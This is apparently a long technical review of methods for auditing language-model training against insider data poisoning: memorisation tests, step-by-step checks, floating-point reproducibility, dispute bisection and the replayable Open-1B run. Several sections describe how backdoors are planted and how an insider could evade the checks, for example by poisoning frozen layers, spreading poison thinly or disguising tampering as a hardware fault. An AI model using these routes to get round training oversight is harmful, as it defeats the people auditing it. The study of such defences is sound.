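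To craft an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger needs to know what the weights will be when the model trains on it. But changing even one bit of the example changes the seed, which changes the order of the data and all the later weights. In post-training, the starting weights come from the base checkpoint, but the seed could still determine the data order. The seed doesn't protect against an insider who slips unlisted batches into the run, because it depends only on the listed data.

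The auditor's other tool is a short-lived form of memorisation. A language model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text, and the loss falls a little further on examples the model has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen. Choi and colleagues define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on example d

and look at how much M rises between two checkpoints. Suppose that before a segment the average held-out loss is 3.10 and the loss on one example is 3.12, so M is −0.02. After the segment the losses are 3.08 and 3.02, so M is 0.06. The rise of 0.08 suggests that the model really did train on the example in that segment. One example proves little, but the average over many shows a clear peak at the checkpoint straight after their segment, followed by slow forgetting.

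The auditor can use the same measure to estimate how much of the listed data the trainer skipped. They take the 10th percentile of the rise in M among held-out examples as a threshold, then find what share of the segment's examples fall below it. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10 per cent of them should fall below the threshold. If 6 per cent of the whole segment falls below it, the trainer skipped at most about 60 per cent of the segment.

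Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), saving 18 checkpoints after the start. They also used published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

| Attack | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joining checkpoints from two runs | GPT-2 | An unusually large weight change at the join, and no memory of the earlier data after it |
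| Inventing checkpoints by interpolation | GPT-2, Pythia 1B | Held-out loss could look normal, but the memorisation pattern was missing |
| Skipping 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the listed data | GPT-2 | The estimate separated honest segments from all three |
| Skipping listed data | Pythia 410M and 1B | The estimate worked |
| Skipping listed data | Pythia 70M | The estimate was too loose |
| Adding 50 per cent more text of the same kind, or 5 per cent of computer code, to one segment | GPT-2 | The memorisation test found nothing; the weight change was unusually large, and a replay exposed the addition |
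| Adding about 3 per cent more text to one segment | Pythia 70M | A replay exposed the addition |

The memorisation tests take about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for the original run. The auditor measures the loss on four samples, each 1 per cent of the data, and measuring the loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text (4 × 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 0.013). Replaying suspicious segments takes additional compute.

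For those replays, Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the recorded and replayed results by the average length of the two updates. An accurate replay scores close to zero. This score exposes forgeries that rely on a near-zero learning rate. In the earlier example, the recorded update was 0.004 long and the replayed one almost zero, so the score would be 0.004 ÷ 0.002, or 2, the highest possible.

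For a company worried about insiders, the most important results are those for added data. The auditor can test memorisation only for listed examples, and an insider's poisoned examples would not be listed. The auditor therefore has to rely on the size of the weight changes and on replays. The weight changes reveal an addition only if it is large and confined to a few segments, since adding data throughout the run would raise all the changes together. An insider could also keep the weight changes normal by removing as much listed data as they added. This would work less well for a large addition, because the memorisation test might reveal the missing data.

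The additions in the experiments were also far larger than a poisoner might need. Each GPT-2 segment had about 490 million tokens, so the 5 per cent that was computer code came to about 25 million. The 250 malicious documents in the Anthropic experiment would total 250,000 tokens if each was 1,000 tokens long, a hundredth as much. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot detect inserted backdoors or other small additions, and that any check that uses much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a difference of a few examples.

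They also concede that the method can miss small direct edits to the weights, which might plant a backdoor too, and that a trainer might disguise a large weight change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than the one in the record. They add that the method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training and nobody can derive a seed from it beforehand.

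### Checking each step as it happens

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a scheme aimed directly at insiders. The trainer is an employee developing a language model, and the auditor might be the employee's supervisor. The auditor checks the training as it proceeds, so the company could stop a poisoned run at once instead of discovering the problem after paying for the whole run.

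The check works as follows:

1. The trainer and auditor start from the same checkpoint.
2. The trainer trains the whole model on one batch, then hands over the new weights, the batch and the settings.
3. The auditor runs the same batch through the model but updates only the last layers, leaving the earlier ones frozen.
4. The auditor accepts the step if ‖R′ − R‖ < ε, where R is the last layers in the trainer's new checkpoint, R′ is the auditor's version of them, and ε is the tolerance.

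The auditor sets ε by repeating honest training several times and measuring how far apart the results usually are. The smallest version of the check covers only the language-modelling head, the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

Freezing the earlier layers doesn't affect the auditor's check of a single step, because the update to the last layers depends on the weights at the start of the step, which the trainer and auditor share. By the next step, the trainer's earlier layers have changed while the auditor's are still frozen, so the two versions drift apart even if everyone is honest. When Seddik and colleagues let the auditor check up to four steps at once on a Llama model, detection got worse.

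Freezing also saves computation. An ordinary training step runs the batch forward through every layer, then works backward through them all to calculate the updates, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The auditor must still run the full forward pass but can stop the backward pass after the last few layers. At best, the check therefore takes a little over a third of the computation of a training step. The paper's abstract says that checking is three times faster than training, but the results section says this is "sometimes" true and gives Falcon 3 1B as the example. An auditor who checks every step should expect to add at least a third to the computing bill.

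Seddik and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They planted two kinds of backdoor, one that made the model refuse harmless requests containing a trigger and one that made it comply with harmful requests. To measure how well the backdoors worked, they poisoned between 10 and 75 per cent of the examples in a batch. The table gives the results for the refusal backdoor and the smallest share of poisoned examples that clearly showed up when the auditor checked only the final layer.

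| Model | Refusals with trigger, 10% poison | Refusals with trigger, 25% poison | Poison visible in final layer from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56% | 88% | 50% |
| Falcon 3 1B | 43% | 70% | about 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16% | 69% | about 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25% | 84% | about 10% |

Llama was the easiest model to poison at 10 per cent, although its results varied widely between runs. The check that covered the fewest layers also worked worst on Llama. Checking a few more layers improved detection, including on Llama. The backdoor for harmful requests was harder to plant, and at 10 per cent poison it worked less than a fifth of the time on every model.

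The researchers also had the trainer secretly run one to three extra poisoned steps before reporting, which was easier to detect. On the smaller Qwen model, three hidden steps produced a distance more than three times as large as a single poisoned step.

These results are encouraging but incomplete. "Visible" means that the poisoned weights were further from the auditor's than honest weights were. Seddik and colleagues report the ratio of these distances, but not how often a fixed tolerance would catch an attack or wrongly flag an honest trainer. A check on every step needs a very low rate of false alarms, because a rate of one in a thousand would produce ten in a run of 10,000 steps. The method also assumes that the trainer and auditor use identical hardware. It suits LoRA, a popular and inexpensive form of fine-tuning, poorly because LoRA doesn't change the final layer. Seddik and colleagues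 have not tested the method on large models or reinforcement learning.

An insider who knows how the check works could also get around it. Because the auditor never compares the earlier layers, the insider could update those with a poisoned batch and the last layers with the approved one, and the last layers would match. At the next step, the auditor would start from the insider's new checkpoint and accept the poisoned layers. Seddik and colleagues don't report testing this attack. If the auditor replayed some steps in full, choosing them at random after the trainer had handed over the weights, the attack would be riskier, but the check would save less computation.

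### Would it notice a few poisoned examples?

Spot checks would probably miss an insider who spread poisoned examples thinly across many batches, at least while honest replays still differ. The batches in the experiments had 16,384 tokens, with at most 128 tokens in each example, so a batch held at least 128 examples. A 10 per cent share is then about 13 poisoned examples in one batch. An insider with 300 examples to hide could put one in each of 300 batches, a share of less than 1 per cent and far below any that Seddik and colleagues tested.

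By a rough calculation, one poisoned example would be much harder to detect than 13. In plain gradient descent, the update is an average over the batch, so one poisoned example moves the weights about a thirteenth as far as 13 similar ones do. Suppose honest noise alone produces a distance of 1, and 13 poisoned examples raise it to 1.5. If the noise and the poison push in unrelated directions, their squares add, so the poison alone contributes √(1.5² − 1²), or about 1.12. One example would contribute about 0.09 and raise the distance to √(1² + 0.09²), or 1.004. The auditor would miss it unless honest distances varied by less than half a per cent. The researchers used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update, so real figures would differ, but the auditor would still have to distinguish the poison from the noise.

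An auditor might do better by adding up the differences over many steps, because random noise partly cancels out while poison that keeps pushing in the same direction accumulates. After 300 steps, the noise in this example would grow to about √300, or 17, and the poison to about 26. The poison would then be easy to see, if the noise were random and the poison kept pushing the same way. Seddik and colleagues did not try this.

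Removing the noise would be more reliable, because the auditor could then set the tolerance to zero and detect one poisoned example in a fully replayed step as easily as a thousand.

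## Why a rerun gives different weights, and two ways to settle the difference

The noise comes mostly from rounding. Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so nearly every addition in training introduces a small rounding error. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes the errors, which can change the total.

### Sums that depend on their order

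FP16, a common 16-bit format, can hold every whole number up to 2,048 but only even numbers from there to 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which the computer rounds back to 2,048. Adding another 1 has the same result. If the computer adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and then 2,050:

(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048

2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050

Using more digits makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't remove them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which a computer adds three numbers in 32-bit precision and then rounds the total to 16 bits.

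| Order of addition | 32-bit total | Rounded to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| (10.02 + 13.1628132) + 0.2 | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
| (10.02 + 0.2) + 13.1628132 | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

The 32-bit totals differ by about two millionths. One is exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers and the other is just above it, so they round in different directions. After rounding, the difference is about 8,000 times as large.

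Training a language model involves an enormous number of such sums, many with thousands of terms. Once a single weight differs in its last bit, every later step starts from different weights.

### What changes the order

Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast because they split each long sum among many parallel threads and then combine the partial sums. Several things affect how they split the sum and combine the parts.

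| Source of difference | Why the result changes | Can it differ between two runs on the same machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Threads add their partial sums to a shared total in whatever order they finish | Yes |
| Choice of kernel, the small program that performs one operation | Different kernels cut the same sum into different pieces | Yes, if the software times several kernels and keeps the fastest |
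| Batch size | A different number of examples can lead to a different kernel or a different cut | Only if someone changes the settings |
| Split of work across GPUs | Each GPU rounds its own share before the shares are combined | Only if the arrangement changes, for example after a breakdown |
| Communication order | GPUs can combine their results in a different sequence | Yes, unless the software fixes the sequence |
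| GPU model | The number of cores, the memory and the internal rounding differ | No |
| Library, compiler or driver version | A new version may reorder the same operations | No, until someone installs an update |

Some of these choices are hard to see. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's matrix library picks its kernels by unpublished rules, and that the GPU driver sometimes finishes compiling a program as the program loads. A driver update can therefore change the results of a program that nobody has edited.

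In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same search for the fastest kernel on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. The search chose the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one shape, because the fastest candidates were nearly tied. With NVIDIA's library, none of seven test multiplications gave identical bits on all three GPUs. Where results differed between two GPUs, at least 88 per cent of the output numbers differed, but by at most a few millionths of the output's scale.

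Differences can also come from the prompt, not just from rounding. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into its instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone made outputs diverge on up to 37.6 per cent of prompts. An auditor could easily mistake this for hardware noise. If a model generates rollouts with such a template, the training transcript has to include the date.

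Determinism means the same computation gives the same bits each time on the same machine and software. Bitwise reproducibility is harder because the bits must also match on different kinds of hardware. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU, but different types of GPU produced different models even with the same software, seed and deterministic settings.

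An auditor who can rent the developer's GPU model and install the same software needs only determinism. Bitwise reproducibility also lets the auditor avoid the developer's drivers and libraries, in case someone has tampered with them, and helps if the original hardware is no longer available.

Making training deterministic can have little effect on its speed. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at ByteDance fixed the random seeds, kernels and communication order in their large training runs, and the time per step changed by less than 0.01 per cent. Keeping results bit-for-bit identical when the batch size changes can slow computation more. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier set of kernels that did this but reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20 per cent.

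### How far ordinary reruns drift

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of leaving deterministic settings off. They post-trained models with a billion parameters using instruction tuning, then direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The random seed for post-training determined only the order of the examples.

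In short tests, two runs with the same base model, seed and GPU arrangement had the same loss for the first two steps and different losses from the third. The researchers also measured the distance between the finished models' weights, using the same calculation as in the Proof-of-Learning example.

| What changed between the two runs | Pairs of models | Distance between final weights |
|---|---|---|
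| Nothing | 1 | 6.40 |
| How instruction tuning was split across the GPUs | 12 | 8.97 on average |
| Order of the examples | 18 | 34.3 on average |

Repeating the run exactly therefore changed the weights about a fifth as much as reshuffling the data did, although this figure comes from a single pair. The models' behaviour hardly changed. In the twelve pairs with different GPU arrangements, refusal rates on seven sets of test prompts differed by at most 2.23 percentage points, and the same jailbreaks tended to work on both models.

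A researcher would call this a successful replication, but the hashes would not match. An auditor who compared only the final weights would need a tolerance of at least 6.40 to accept the rerun.

Pretraining runs drifted much further. Chang, Kuo and colleagues started three runs from identical weights with the same seed. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed, and the overall difference was about 2.5 millionths of the weights' size. By step 100 it had grown to about 2 per cent. The logged loss, printed to only four digits, showed no difference until somewhere between steps 7 and 26.

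Repeating a full pretraining run with the same seed produced a model 94 per cent as far from the original as one trained with a different seed. After the same safety training, the original and the repeat were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks. Without determinism, an auditor who repeated pretraining from the beginning could not even expect the new model to behave like the old one.

### Recording the close calls

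Srivastava and colleagues found a way for two different types of GPU to produce identical weights. The trainer computes with more digits than the model needs, rounds frequently, and records the rounding decisions that another GPU might make differently.

1. The trainer computes the output of each layer in 64-bit precision, on both the forward and the backward pass.
2. The trainer rounds every number in the output to 32 bits before using it again. This removes most differences between GPUs, because they usually affect only the last few digits.
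3. For each number, the trainer logs "up", "down" or "ignore". The entry is "ignore" unless the number was close to the boundary where rounding changes direction.
4. The trainer hashes the weights at regular intervals and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.
5. The auditor repeats the training on another type of GPU. If the auditor's own rounding disagrees with a logged "up" or "down", the auditor follows the log.
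6. The auditor compares the root of their own tree with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the auditor works down the two trees to find the first interval where the weights diverged.

The log is necessary because nearly equal results can round differently. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, the trainer's GPU might give 7.5001, which rounds to 8, while the auditor's gives 7.4999, which would round to 7. Because the trainer logged "up", the auditor also uses 8.

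Now suppose the trainer gets 7.9999 and the auditor gets 8.0001. Both would round to 8 without the log, but the trainer rounds up. If the trainer logged "up", the auditor would round 8.0001 up to 9. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" for any number already close to its rounded value.

The researchers tested the method on every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types (the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti). They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The weights matched exactly in every case, whereas rounding without the log did not work.

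| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log per training step, one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log per training step, packed and compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Entries the auditor needed per step | about 25 | about 21 |

With unoptimised software, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For GPT-2, the log was less than a hundredth the size of the checkpoints that Proof-of-Learning would store if it saved one at every step.

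The log is still large. Each GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens, so fine-tuning on 1.1 million tokens would produce about 43 gigabytes. At the same rate, a billion tokens would produce about 39 terabytes, and a larger model would need more because it computes more numbers for each token. The auditor used only about 20 of the 92 million entries in each step, but nobody can yet reliably predict which ones the auditor will need.

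The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the auditor's result. To limit this, the auditor should follow an entry only when their own value is also close to the boundary. The trainer could then choose only between two neighbouring values at a few places in each step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, because the trainer still has to use the approved data and settings. They are probably right, but they haven't proved it and leave the question to future work. Even twenty free choices allow about a million combinations in a single step, and later steps can magnify the differences.

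### Finding the first disputed operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where two parties have run the same training and reported different weights, and a referee with little computing power has to decide who is right. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, a company developing a network in which people can rent computing power from strangers. Verde depends on honest parties getting identical bits on different hardware, so the team wrote a library called RepOps to make this possible.

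If the parties started from the same weights and ended with different ones, there must be a step where their weights matched at the start and differed at the end. They can find it by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of steps in question. Suppose the run has 1,024 steps and the parties first diverged at step 619.

| Comparison | Checkpoint after step | Hashes | Steps still in question |
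|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Same | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Different | 513–640 |
| 4 | 576 | Same | 577–640 |
| 5 | 608 | Same | 609–640 |
| 6 | 624 | Different | 609–624 |
| 7 | 616 | Same | 617–624 |
| 8 | 620 | Different | 617–620 |
| 9 | 618 | Same | 619–620 |
| 10 | 619 | Different | 619 |

Ten comparisons are enough, and the parties exchange only hashes. Verde saves time by comparing many hashes in each round. With 32 per round, the parties would first compare every 32nd checkpoint and find that they agreed at step 608 but not at step 640. They would then replay steps 609 to 640, hash the weights after each step, and identify step 619 in the second round.

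The parties don't hash every step during the original run because hashing a large model is slow. An eight-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds on the computer that Arun and colleagues used. If each party saves 20 checkpoints per round, the weights for a model of that size take up a few hundred gigabytes, and settling a dispute means replaying less than 6 per cent of the run. Saving 100 cuts the replay to about 1 per cent but takes a few terabytes.

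The referee could now rerun step 619, but even one step requires loading the whole model. Verde therefore divides the step into operations, such as one matrix multiplication or one update to a block of weights. For each operation, both parties record what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first record that differs and deals with it in one of three ways:

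- If the parties disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the approved design of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source, which is the starting checkpoint, the training data or an earlier operation that both parties accept.
- If they agree about the operation and its inputs but not the output, the referee recomputes that one operation.

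Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole model.

A company could use the same procedure to compare its original run with an independent rerun. If an insider's 300 extra examples first entered the training at step 619, the runs would first differ there, in the input to the operation that reads the batch. The referee could see, without computing anything, that the batch didn't match the approved data, and investigators would know which step to examine. If the insider had changed the optimizer instead, the difference would appear in an operation that updates the weights.

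Verde gives the right answer as long as at least one party is honest. If both parties use the same compromised library or the same altered data, their weights match and no dispute begins. Arun and colleagues similarly warn against choosing parties that might collude or share a data centre. The procedure at least doubles the cost of training, because two parties have to train the model.

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that Judge, a prediction market, already uses Verde to check evaluations. That is a much smaller job than training a frontier model. Neither Verde nor the rounding log has yet been extended to training on many GPUs at once, although ByteDance and Google have made large runs deterministic on their own hardware.

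### What a mismatch proves

If two deterministic runs give different weights, at least one of them did not carry out the recorded computation. Tampering is one possible reason. The transcript may also be incomplete, the auditor may have installed the wrong library version, or a chip may have produced a wrong result.

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error, and training continues with that result. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report that it caused six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate that it occurred once every week or two while training Gemini.

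Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud company had withdrawn from service and paired each with a healthy one. They made training deterministic, so any difference within a pair had to come from the fault. During pretraining, the loss looked almost identical on healthy and faulty machines while the weights steadily drifted apart. One faulty machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly.

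They also fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have after reshuffling the data. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on one set, and the finished model got every question wrong. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that an error's size is a poor predictor of its harm, because some large errors fade while others keep biasing later updates.

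Faulty hardware can look like a software bug or sabotage. Zheng and colleagues describe ten ByteDance runs that started from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. A defective GPU made the loss jump in six of them, at different steps. In such cases, the company's engineers had often spent days or weeks looking for bugs. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs, and about 40 per cent of the faults appeared only after roughly a year of use.

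ByteDance now finds these GPUs by replay. Its system gives two halves of the cluster the same batch, compares hashes of their intermediate results, and then narrows the search to a single GPU. The system has handled 40 incidents. The method resembles Verde's search for the first disputed operation, but the engineers are looking for a bad chip instead of a dishonest party.

Google has used replay in this way for years. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, credits "fully deterministic infrastructure" with helping engineers find the causes of failures quickly. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster version for a run that used several groups of 8,960 chips spread across data centres. If a step produces suspicious measurements, the system repeats it immediately and compares checksums from each chip. The system replayed about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those replays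 revealed a hardware fault, or about 15 faulty steps in every 100,000.

These figures show that deterministic replay can work at the scale of a frontier model, but Google's system would not catch a careful insider. It replays a step only when something looks wrong, so a poisoned batch with normal measurements would not trigger a replay. Even if the step were replayed, the batch would pass, because the replay uses the same data.

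An outside auditor would also need more records than Google needs for an immediate repeat. The Gemini 2.5 run lost hardware several times an hour and continued with fewer chips until the missing ones recovered. How the work is split among chips can affect rounding, so the transcript would probably have to include every change in the split, along with any steps that engineers discarded and repeated.

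After a mismatch, investigators can rerun the disputed step on several healthy machines. If they agree with the original run, the auditor's rerun was wrong. If they agree with the auditor's rerun, the original run was wrong, because of either a fault or an unrecorded change. Testing the original GPU may show which it was, but a defective GPU can still pass. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each defective GPU, some failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

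The pattern of errors may help distinguish a hardware fault from tampering. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports simulations of faults in a GPU's circuits. Most of the corrupted numbers had more than one wrong bit, and the errors tended to recur at regular intervals that matched the way the GPU groups its threads. A poisoned batch should not produce that pattern, although an attacker might imitate it. Investigators would need the step's intermediate results to see the pattern.

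An insider could pass off tampering as a hardware fault. At the rate in Google's run, 10,000 steps of post-training would include one or two faulty ones, and an auditor who dismissed every isolated mismatch as a bad chip could dismiss a poisoned step too. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, reduced the damage from faults by recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked harmful. Similarly, after an audit, a company can go back to the last checkpoint that matched, repeat the rest of the training on healthy machines, and evaluate the new weights before releasing them. This removes an error or an unlisted example from the disputed steps even if nobody finds out how it got there.

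## Open-1B: a pretraining run that anyone can replay step by step

In September 2026 Gensyn, the company behind Verde, released a language model called Open-1B along with the materials for repeating its pretraining. These materials include the full dataset, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for every step, and a program that reruns a step on a single machine and compares the result bit for bit. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) call it the first "fully auditable" open-source language model.

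The model has 1.61 billion parameters. It trained on 400 billion tokens over 80,957 steps. Training took 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in six servers.

An auditor can check Open-1B's base checkpoint by replaying training from the random starting weights, which come from a published seed.

### Making different chips agree

RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues introduced with Verde, replaces the usual GPU kernels with slower ones that produce bit-for-bit identical results across NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs. It adds the numbers in every sum in the same order on every machine, even where a different order would be faster.

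Chips can also differ in how they calculate a × b + c, which neural networks do constantly. They can round once at the end, or round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits is calculating 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding only at the end gives 0.0088, but rounding the product first gives 5.61 − 5.60, or 0.01. Compilers use different methods on different hardware, so RepOps makes every chip round twice.

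Apple's GPUs replace subnormal numbers, which are extremely close to zero, with zero. NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. RepOps makes all of them replace subnormals with zero. Donaghy and colleagues present this as an example of a general rule that machines can only be made to agree if they are all held to the behaviour of the least capable one.

Chips from different manufacturers produce different random numbers from the same seed, because each manufacturer has its own generator. On an NVIDIA GPU, the numbers also depend on how the software divides the work among threads. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the thousandth number is the same however many threads share the work.

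Chips also disagree on functions such as exponentials, because they approximate them in different ways. Ortega, Decker and Boneville write in *Introducing REE* that RepOps uses correctly rounded versions of the most important functions. A correctly rounded result is the representable number closest to the exact answer, so it is the same on every chip.

Most of Open-1B's multiplications use int8, a format that can represent 256 whole numbers. The software scales and rounds the values, multiplies them, and adds the products as 32-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so these sums are the same in any order.

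### One order of data for any cluster

The auditor also has to train on the same text in the same order. Ordinary data-loading software distributes documents differently when the number of GPUs changes, but Open-1B's order depends only on the seed and the list of data files.

The data comes from four public collections: ordinary web pages, educational web pages, computer code, and maths and science texts. One random generator picks which collection supplies the next document. Other generators shuffle the files in each collection and the documents in each file. The software joins the documents end to end and cuts them into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. Each training step uses the next group of windows.

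The size of the cluster affects only which GPU processes each window. In a cluster of 48 GPUs, window 130 goes to GPU 34, because 130 divided by 48 leaves a remainder of 34. In a cluster of eight, it goes to GPU 2, and an auditor with one GPU processes every window on it. If some hardware fails, engineers can continue on a smaller cluster without changing the order of the text.

### Replaying 48 GPUs on one

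For most of the run, each step covered about 4.7 million tokens. Each of the 48 GPUs processed six small batches of four windows and calculated a gradient, a list showing how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The cluster averaged the gradients and used the result to update the weights. The audit program plays the part of each GPU in turn:

1. It loads the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the data at the start of the step.
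2. It runs GPU 0's six batches one after another and averages their gradients.
3. It does the same for GPUs 1 to 7, which shared a server with GPU 0. It adds the eight results in numerical order and averages them.
4. It repeats this for the other five servers, then adds the six server averages in the same order as the cluster did:

   ((g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃)) + (g₄ + g₅)

5. It divides by six, updates the weights, and compares the hash of the result with the published one.

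Adding the six servers' totals from left to right would be simpler but would round differently. To save memory, the program adds two totals as soon as both are ready and moves those it isn't using to disk.

Even averages can differ in the last bit, because an ordinary processor divides by six and rounds the answer, while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded value of one sixth. The cluster and the audit program therefore both multiply by the same precomputed value.

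The order of these sums, unlike the order of the windows, depends on the cluster, so the transcript still has to record any change in the cluster's size.

### What the slowdown consists of

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary PyTorch on the same model, data and GPUs. They turned hashing off for this test.

| Software | Tokens per second, one server | Tokens per second, six servers |
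|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 (12.2 times slower) | 129,100 (8.8 times slower) |
| RepOps, int8, as used for Open-1B | 42,100 (6.8 times slower) | 217,500 (5.2 times slower) |

The gap narrows on six servers because PyTorch loses more of its speed to the slow network between them. During the actual run, useful calculation took up about 5 per cent of the GPUs' theoretical peak speed. PyTorch reached 27 per cent on six servers and 41 per cent on one.

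The full slowdown is greater than 5.2-fold. That figure compares int8 with 16-bit training, although int8 is faster on these GPUs, and it leaves out hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, six servers processed 169,400 tokens a second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch.

The published measurements allow a rough breakdown of a typical 28-second step on six servers.

| Part of the step | Time |
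|---|---|
| Kernels, and communication inside each server | about 19 seconds |
| Combining gradients between servers | 2.6 seconds |
| Hashing | about 6 seconds |
| The whole step in PyTorch, for comparison | about 4 seconds |

The kernels cause most of the slowdown. Hashing should be the easiest part to speed up, because the software currently copies the data from the GPUs to the main processors before hashing it. Donaghy and colleagues expect that hashing on the GPUs would nearly eliminate the delay.

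In a separate test, exchanging gradients between servers in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's standard method with two servers, but 3.5 times as long with six. The fixed-order method pairs servers off, and because six is not a power of two, it needs extra rounds to combine the leftover pair with the rest.

The researchers chose int8 to recover some of the lost speed, but this made the model worse. Its final training loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the same model trained in 16-bit PyTorch on the same sequence of text, which means Open-1B typically gave the correct next token about 18 per cent less probability. Its average benchmark score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. OLMo 2 was trained on ten times as much text, so the whole difference can't be attributed to int8.

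Int8 also made training unstable in early attempts. A common remedy is to round numbers up or down at random so that the errors average out, but this would have required a reproducible random generator in the optimizer. The team instead recalculated the spacing of the int8 values from the weights at every step, which added about 2 per cent to the time.

Repeatability on matching hardware slows training much less. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned models deterministically on one type of GPU. Determinism and record-keeping together added 13 to 50 per cent to the training time of a seven-billion-parameter model, depending on the length of the texts, and up to 79 per cent for a smaller model.

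This gives a company with a second identical cluster an option that uses less cluster time. At PyTorch's speed, Open-1B's 48 GPUs could have processed all 400 billion tokens in about four days. Even if determinism had doubled that time, the company could have trained the model and then rerun the whole job in about 16 days of cluster time, compared with 27.8 days for training it once with RepOps. RepOps, however, lets people without a cluster take part and lets auditors use different chips and drivers from the developer's.

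### How long one GPU would take

Donaghy and colleagues give no timings for the audit program. An estimate can start from the throughput of one server with eight H100s, which processed 42,100 tokens a second, or about 5,260 per GPU.

4.72 million tokens ÷ 5,260 per second ≈ 900 seconds, or 15 minutes, for a typical step

400 billion tokens ÷ 5,260 per second ≈ 76 million seconds, or 2.4 years, for the whole run

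These estimates assume that a GPU works as fast alone as it does in the server. Hashing might add as much as a minute per step. Steps in the last tenth of training cover twice as many tokens and would take about half an hour each. The program also runs on Apple computers, CPUs and consumer GPUs, which would generally be slower than an H100.

### Starting between two checkpoints

Only one step in 100 begins at a saved checkpoint. An auditor who wants to check step 250 needs the weights after step 249, but the nearest earlier checkpoint is from step 200. Donaghy and colleagues don't explain how the audit program deals with this. Xia and colleagues describe the obvious solution, which is to load the earlier checkpoint and replay every step from there. They warn that the checkpoint must contain the optimizer's state, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the data, and the state of any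 random generators, as well as the weights.

An H100 would therefore need about 13 hours on average to reach and check a randomly chosen step. The auditor can compare hashes at every step along the way, so none of this work is wasted, but having to replay those steps makes a block of 100 the natural unit for an audit. Open-1B has 810 such blocks, so 810 volunteers with one H100 each could check the whole run in about two days if they took different blocks.

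Gensyn could also send an auditor the missing state for step 249. The auditor wouldn't need to trust the company, because checking the state against the published hash would reveal any change.

### Who checks every step?

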